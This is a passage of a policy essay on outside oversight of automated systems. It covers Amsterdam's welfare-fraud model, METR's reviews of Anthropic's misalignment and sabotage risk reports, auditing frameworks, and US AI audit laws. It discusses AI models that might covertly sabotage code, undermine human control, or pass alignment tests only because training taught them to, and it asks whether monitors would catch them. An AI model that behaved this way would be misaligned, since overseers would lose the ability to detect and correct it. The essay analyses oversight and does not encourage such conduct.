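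By the council's figure, about 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. Even if the model flagged 100 and caught all 30, it would still send investigators after 70 people who had committed no fraud. The city answered that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common, and that caseworkers already investigated many people needlessly. Measuring bias could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the benefits of finding errors justified scoring every applicant.

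The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The city also tested the model for bias by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups and, unusually, ran the same test on its caseworkers.

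| Who chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Adjusted model, before the pilot | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Adjusted model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's data scientists corrected this by reweighting the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more to Western applicants who had made them. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

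Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic would not protect people with several, such as migrant women. The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and covered nearly 1,600 real applications, each of which a caseworker also reviewed. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved attention. The bias had reversed, and the journalists found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked.

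The reports do not establish why the correction failed. New applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations. With 1,600 applications, the number of wrongly flagged people in each group may also have been so small that chance affected the results. Either way, the tests on old data had made the city too confident.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

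The council had asked for the same decision 20 months earlier. Its advice changed the model's design, but the pilot's results stopped the project. Its opposition may have made it harder for a politician to defend a biased model, though nobody can separate that influence from the memory of earlier Dutch welfare scandals. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) accurately credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but the council's most important advice was against using the algorithm at all.

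Giving the council more power would also have had drawbacks. If it had been able to veto the project in 2022, the city would have saved money and spared some applicants, but it would have lost the evidence from the live pilot. The project manager doubted that any version could have won the council over. Similarly, Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a later study of benefit recipients, reports that even a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly.

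People who object to building a system at all have little reason to keep attending a council that can advise only on its design, and Amsterdam's council stopped engaging after six months. A city could instead first ask the council whether to build the system, and publish its reasons if it goes ahead against the council's advice. Officials would then have to answer the objection about fraud rates before spending money on correcting the model's bias, though the council would not have a veto.

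Amsterdam has since gone back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The Participation Council, which had long complained of discrimination in the old system, ceased to exist in 2024.

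## Outside assessments of frontier AI companies

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to drop its fraud model but could not force it to. Outside assessors have no more power over the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they depend on those companies for access.

One of the main assessors is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR looked for risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. The companies cooperate voluntarily, although some have pledged to continue. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies promised in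 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It based this conclusion on its view that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also thought its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it was wrong.

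METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were much less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

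Their reason for agreeing matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. A company that multiplies these invented figures would estimate the risk at 0.05%. An assessor who gives no credit for alignment or safeguards can still say that the risk is at most 1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 2.5%, but the assessor can only say that the risk is at most 50%.

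The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, people who read only the public version could not have known that they were too confident in the monitoring.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work this way can find gaps in an argument and notice what the public version omits, but they are less likely to notice what the company left out of both versions.

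### Deeper access and more redactions

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

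The October reviewers had started under older terms, which let Anthropic redact or block their review, but Anthropic did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its conclusions.

METR then published two documents in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | October review of misalignment | November work on AI research |
|---|---|---|
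| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main assessment |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

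Anthropic let the review appear in full, though it could have blocked it, but redacted most of the best evidence from the assessment, which it had no power to block. This is probably because METR had far more confidential material to write about in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check METR's interpretation of it.

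METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report revealed a difference from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic had written publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its private estimate but made the figure sound further from two than it was.

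Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She thinks published evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods and let scientists outside the industry help set standards. It would also show which evaluators do good work, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

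Details that would help a rival copy Anthropic's safety methods may also help it build a stronger model, which is Anthropic's reason for redacting them. Some redaction is reasonable, but Anthropic decides what to remove, and outsiders cannot tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or only embarrassing.

### What the verdict obliged Anthropic to do

METR had no power to make Anthropic change its models, its monitoring or its report. Any obligation to do so would have had to come from somewhere else, most likely Anthropic's own safety policy.

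Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the company a lot of discretion. Flexibility is the basic design principle of version 3, adopted in 2026, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A finding that a report is "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment is close to the situation that Calvin says the old commitments covered.

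In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

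Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original review. METR (2026) had done the same in March with two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing both reviews prevents a company from getting credit for a corrected version while the criticism of the first one disappears.

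METR could get Anthropic to revise a report, but not to produce an adequate one. In both May and October, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, which can cause the audited company trouble with lenders and investors. METR instead gave readers a favourable conclusion and a criticism of the evidence, and a company can quote whichever it likes. The October verdict gave Anthropic a reason to write a better report next time but did not give anyone the right to demand one.

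### When a company applies its own standard

A company can also act on safety problems without waiting for an outsider. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety.

The people who made those decisions could carry them out, unlike METR's reviewers. Slower training also presumably reduces a developer's lead over rivals, which makes it more believable that the companies took the incidents seriously.

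A company can change its own standard whenever it likes, and outsiders have to trust its account of how a model performed. Suppose a developer cancels a release because the model failed the company's alignment tests. Outsiders would learn that failing the tests can stop a release, but not whether the models the company did release deserved to pass.

An assessor as independent as METR could stop a release, as a developer can, only if a rule required the company to delay the launch until it fixed the problem the assessor found.

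### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) includes such a rule among its options. A safety framework is a company's own policy for keeping catastrophic risks from its models at an acceptable level. By May 2025, twelve companies had published one, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to having outsiders check whether they follow theirs. The paper describes three versions of this check.

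| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
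| Effect of a failure | No delay | Delays until the company complies in a few key areas | Delays until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies would choose among these versions themselves. The minimalist version would do little for accountability, because a company could fail the review, announce that the review had taken place, and release the model on schedule.

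More ambitious assessments also translate the company's framework into specific controls. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor how staff use powerful models. A reviewer working from that promise alone can confirm that a monitoring system exists, while a specific control might require the company to monitor at least 95% of the sessions in which a model can change code. A company that monitored 900 of 1,000 such sessions would then fail.

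Even the stricter check does not show whether the monitoring is adequate, that is, whether it would catch a model that tried to sabotage the code. METR had raised this kind of question about Anthropic.

Compliance reviews could still help. Homewood and colleagues expect staff to tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers, though the paper warns that some staff may censor themselves. It also points out that some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what rivals have released. One company's failure to follow its framework can therefore lower the standard for others, and a published review would show rivals that the company had failed.

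### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mostly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
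| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller view of systems and processes | Company-wide risks with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | No deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

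Auditors need more access at higher levels. This access can cover a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Especially sensitive material might go to only a few members of the audit team, who would read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

For example, an auditor may want to know whether a developer is secretly using a stronger model than the one it submitted for testing. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly test the model it received. At AAL-2, it could compare records of computing power with the models the company declared, and ask staff what they use. A careful company could falsify those records and coach its staff, so AAL-4 would require a way to detect this. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on how to do that.

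METR's October review probably did not go beyond AAL-1, because METR worked from the company's own report. The embedded arrangement looks more like AAL-2. It does not reach the highest levels because the assessors, although they sit in the company's offices, still depend on Anthropic to show them where to look.

The independence rules mostly cover the auditor's ties to the company, through financial disclosure, standard contracts and cooling-off periods between jobs. The company may correct factual errors in a draft but should not influence its conclusions. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. Full reports would go to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

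Anthropic has similar criteria for evaluators, who should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for evaluators who work on the company's hardware. METR's terms changed within weeks from allowing a veto to allowing only redactions. A standard contract would fix such terms in advance. Both sets of terms came from private agreements, so the next company, or the same one next year, could offer worse ones.

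Under another proposal, audit findings would come with stated assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. This would be useful for METR's October verdict, for example, which covered models from July and rested mainly on their limited capabilities. The verdict would lapse once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, covers proposals ranging from certifying models to placing assessors inside companies. The group warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as one that was probably too narrow to change what employers did.

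Safety frameworks have the same weakness because they mostly cover catastrophes. A company could follow its framework while its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by including self-harm and addiction to AI among the risks an auditor should examine. Their audits would still focus on the developer, so they could miss harm caused by a customer's choices, such as the benefits agency's choice of threshold.

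### Immature methods and scarce assessors

Cotra doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass that test. She wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish evidence, as scientists do, before anyone relies on them to certify that a company is safe.

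This is a strong objection to adequacy assessments, and METR's October review supports it, because METR had no test that could settle whether Anthropic's models were misaligned. Outsiders can still do useful work without such a test. METR found the miscounted survey answer without new science, and it could compare the public and private versions of a report by reading them. A reviewer can also check whether a company monitored the sessions it promised to monitor. For now, these modest checks are more reliable than an overall verdict on risk, though they don't establish how risky the models are, which is what most worries people.

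Assessors are also scarce, and the few that exist are close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

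METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence at least three times in 2026, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. But friendship can affect how someone interprets ambiguous evidence even if they are willing to criticise, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The criticisms also don't address the concern about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them.

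To increase the number of assessors, Homewood and colleagues propose pairing accounting firms with AI specialists, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. Large firms could quickly provide people to inspect records and interview staff. I expect them to help less with judging adequacy, because accounting firms often declined to judge systemic risks in Europe's platform audits.

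Both papers have co-authors from METR and SaferAI, which might get more work or influence if outside assessment became routine. This potential conflict of interest strengthens the case for having someone else evaluate the assessors, but it is no reason to reject the papers' advice, since few others know the work well enough to give it.

More assessors with deep access would also give thieves more places to look for secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case.

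Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by logging what reviewers read, dividing sensitive material among them and keeping documents in secure rooms. Giving METR company hardware may also help, if confidential files never leave it. These precautions also make it easier for the company to watch the assessor. Staff who want to report a problem may hesitate to do so on a machine their employer controls.

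Nobody has the job of repeating METR's work. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public assessments of auditors' quality until an official body exists to supervise auditors. An outside checker of the November assessment would need to see the redacted evidence, and Anthropic would also have to agree to that.

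## What audit statutes say: duties, penalties and rules for auditors

METR sees Anthropic's confidential evidence under terms that Anthropic agreed to and could renegotiate. A statute can set such terms for every developer and penalize violations. Three new state laws do some of this, and a bill in Congress would too.

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's two laws date from 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors, and *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) has the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois with an adequacy assessment for the very largest developers.

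None of the audit duties applies yet, so there is no record of how they work in practice.

| | Illinois act | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; register by 2029 | Law; criteria for IVOs by 2028 | Bill; audits due a year after enactment | Bill; first IVO hired within a year of the first licence |
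| Who is audited | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody has to be | Nobody has to be | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, with over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Standard | The act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | None for AI systems, only criteria for IVOs | The developer's own framework | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
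| Independence | No financial interest; fee cannot depend on the result | No conflicting interest; no auditing one's own work | No control by the client; fee cannot depend on the result | As in Illinois | Independence from the AI industry |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | None; the auditee gets the report | IVO tells the state yearly about its methods and funding | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same, but officials can challenge redactions |
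| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Complaints about auditors only | None | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | The same |
| Penalty for the auditee | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, but not for an adverse finding |
| Penalty for the auditor | None | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation | None | Loss of licence |

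### Illinois: an easily noticed duty with a small fine

The Illinois House passed the act by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028.

The audit covers the framework, the reports that developers must publish with each new model, and the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

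A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The act does not count each day without an audit as a separate violation. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could therefore save money by skipping it in the first year, even if the state's Attorney General sued and won the maximum fine. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.03% of that revenue.

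In Illinois, a missing audit would be easy to notice. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed. Only a handful of models are above the computing threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). New York City, by contrast, never knew which employers needed an audit. The main uncertainty in Illinois is whether the Attorney General will sue.

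The same fines apply to a large developer that breaks its own framework. The auditor has to describe any material deviation, so an honest report could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. But the developer can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the copy it sends the state. It can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

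Nobody approves or registers auditors in Illinois, and the act sets no penalty for bad auditors. The Attorney General could argue that a sham audit does not count and fine the developer for lacking a real one, much as the European Commission could under the Digital Services Act. Rechecking the auditor's work may be difficult because, to protect its secrets, the developer may restrict the auditor from taking notes and from copying or keeping documents.

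Under the Illinois act, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of weights. Frontier developers below the Illinois act's revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the Illinois act's fine for failing to report applies only to large developers.

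### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering under AB 1405. An audit is covered if it assesses controls or processes that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, its certifications and the standards it uses. It does not have to pass a test. The state must say on the register that a listing is not an endorsement. But the law also requires auditors to print their registration number on their advertisements, so they may still present the listing as an endorsement.

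The auditor's report must explain the basis for its results, suggest remedies where appropriate and list anything in the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess. The last requirement would have helped readers of the European platform audits, in which firms left out the most contested duties. But in California the report goes only to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

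Lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules before passing the law. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore start work for the client days after finishing the audit. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period to prevent this kind of move.

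Unlike Illinois, California has a way to punish auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Since unregistered auditors cannot sell covered audits, removal would end that part of a firm's business in the state. If the auditor is an accounting firm, the agency must instead pass the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

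The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the law does not provide for routine checks. New York's experience suggests that relying on complaints will uncover few violations. The auditor's own staff are best placed to complain, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or retaliating against them. These protections help only if staff know that an audit was bad, which they won't if everyone at the firm made the same honest mistake.

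SB 813 covers a smaller group of auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the agency must write the criteria for designating them as IVOs and the procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. It must consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. The agency decides how serious a failure must be for an IVO to lose its status.

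The law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. As of July, California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzed an earlier version of the law. According to the same committee's *SB 53*, a 2025 draft of the state's frontier AI law included yearly outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young industry time to grow. The final law left out the audits.

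An early version of SB 813 rewarded developers for being audited by giving them a defence in injury lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified their model. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

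The early version would have given companies a strong reason to buy a certificate and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final version avoids that danger, but it gives companies little reason to hire an IVO unless a customer, an insurer or another law requires it.

In June 2026 the bill still provided for a seven-member commission that would write a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding safety standard for AI systems. The final law also dropped this commission, and the criteria it calls for apply to the IVO rather than the AI system. California will therefore have rules for assessing auditors before it has a general standard for AI systems.

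### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

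The bill's thresholds include spending as well as revenue. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the bill but too small for the Illinois audit. Counting spending makes sense for catastrophic risks, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

The compliance audit copies much of the Illinois text, with two useful additions. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit by following a framework that requires almost nothing.

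Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to answer the much harder question of whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

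Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if an assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the assessor puts it at 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to say which estimate is right. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

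An assessment would start a series of deadlines.

1. **Day 0.** The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot keep it from the government.
2. **By day 14.** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. **By day 21.** The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. It has seven days from receiving the developer's answer.
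4. **By day 30.** The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy.

The IVO would repeat the assessment at least every six months. If new information overturned a favourable finding between assessments, the IVO would have seven days to report this, and the developer would have 21 days to respond to the Under Secretary.

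The bill does not require the developer to publish the IVO's opinion from the third step, so the public could learn what was wrong, subject to redactions, but not whether the IVO thought the planned repair would work. The redactions would get more scrutiny than they do now, because the federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review them. When Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, there was no official who could be asked to review the redactions.

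### What the fines would punish

A very large developer would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, if it:

- failed to hire an IVO or denied it access;
- missed a deadline for responding to an assessment;
- refused an extra assessment that the Under Secretary ordered;
- failed to publish the report; or
- misrepresented something important in its post-assessment report.

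The list includes neither an adverse adequacy finding nor a refusal to make the corrections that the IVO recommends. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring would probably miss an attempt at sabotage by its model, but sees no imminent danger. On day 14 the developer answers that it will improve the monitoring in two years. On day 21 the IVO calls this inadequate, and on day 30 the developer files its paperwork. This developer would owe nothing, while one that repaired its monitoring at once but filed ten days late could owe $10 million.

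A developer could be penalized indirectly in some cases. If it broke its own framework, it could be fined under the section on compliance, whatever the IVO thought of its safeguards. If it promised a repair without intending to make it, it might have misrepresented something important, and the IVO would have to report any promise that turned out to be inaccurate. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow the government to order repairs. But that phrase comes from a passage about licensing IVOs, and the list of finable violations does not mention the rules.

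An adverse adequacy finding would therefore not be punishable by itself. This choice is defensible because the finding may rest on a disputed estimate, such as 3% instead of 1%, and an IVO whose opinion triggered a large fine would face more pressure to soften it. A better compromise might be to penalise a developer that leaves a specific, agreed fault in place after a deadline. As written, the bill would require developers to respond to their assessors but would rely mainly on publicity to get them to act on the advice.

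### Emergency orders

The government could stop a model only if the danger were imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". An IVO that found such a danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

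Anyone who violated an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Willful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison. A federal court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but it could not review a provisional order before the final one was issued, except on constitutional claims.

These are the only provisions in the three state laws and the bill that let a government take a dangerous model out of use. They don't cover cases where an IVO considers a model's safeguards inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but officials would have no alternative if the procedure proved too slow.

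### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The bill lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence, including a misleading application plan, a loss of independence and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

On the most demanding ground, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. To avoid this, the IVO would have to show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them rather than because of any flaw in the IVO's own work.

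For example, suppose an IVO approves a model's safeguards in March, and in June someone proves that they never worked. The IVO loses its licence even if it was careful, because it did not report the fault. If it had reported the fault in March and recommended a repair that would have worked, and the developer had ignored the recommendation, the IVO would keep its licence.

This rule gives an IVO a reason to report every doubt and to recommend more corrections than necessary. But because the developer chooses its IVO, an IVO that wants future contracts also has a reason to be lenient. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest and funding rules to the Under Secretary. A firm whose main customers are AI developers also seems unlikely to be fully independent of the AI industry. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office,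 which audits the government for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs are independent and whether there are enough of them.

The Under Secretary could check for bad approvals by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Unlike the Gujarat trial, however, the bill does not guarantee such back-checks or require a different IVO to do them.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misstating or omitting important facts, but it sets no fine for doing so. Other federal laws against lying to the government may apply. An auditor doing the simpler compliance audit would need no licence and face no penalty under the bill.

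### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The injured person, or the family, would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

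Carelessness alone would therefore never make an IVO liable. Under a rule like this one, the breast implant victims' negligence claims against TÜV Rheinland would have failed. The exception also does not cover financial losses, so a hospital chain that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately lied about the model's safeguards.

The argument for immunity is that few organisations could afford to assess frontier models without it. A single catastrophe could cost far more than a nonprofit or a consultancy is worth, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Fear of liability also leads auditors to say less, as it may have in Europe's platform audits. But a cap on damages, or immunity for honest mistakes only, would address the same problem while leaving victims some protection against a reckless assessor. As drafted, the bill depends almost entirely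 on one official to discipline IVOs.

### What would happen to the state laws

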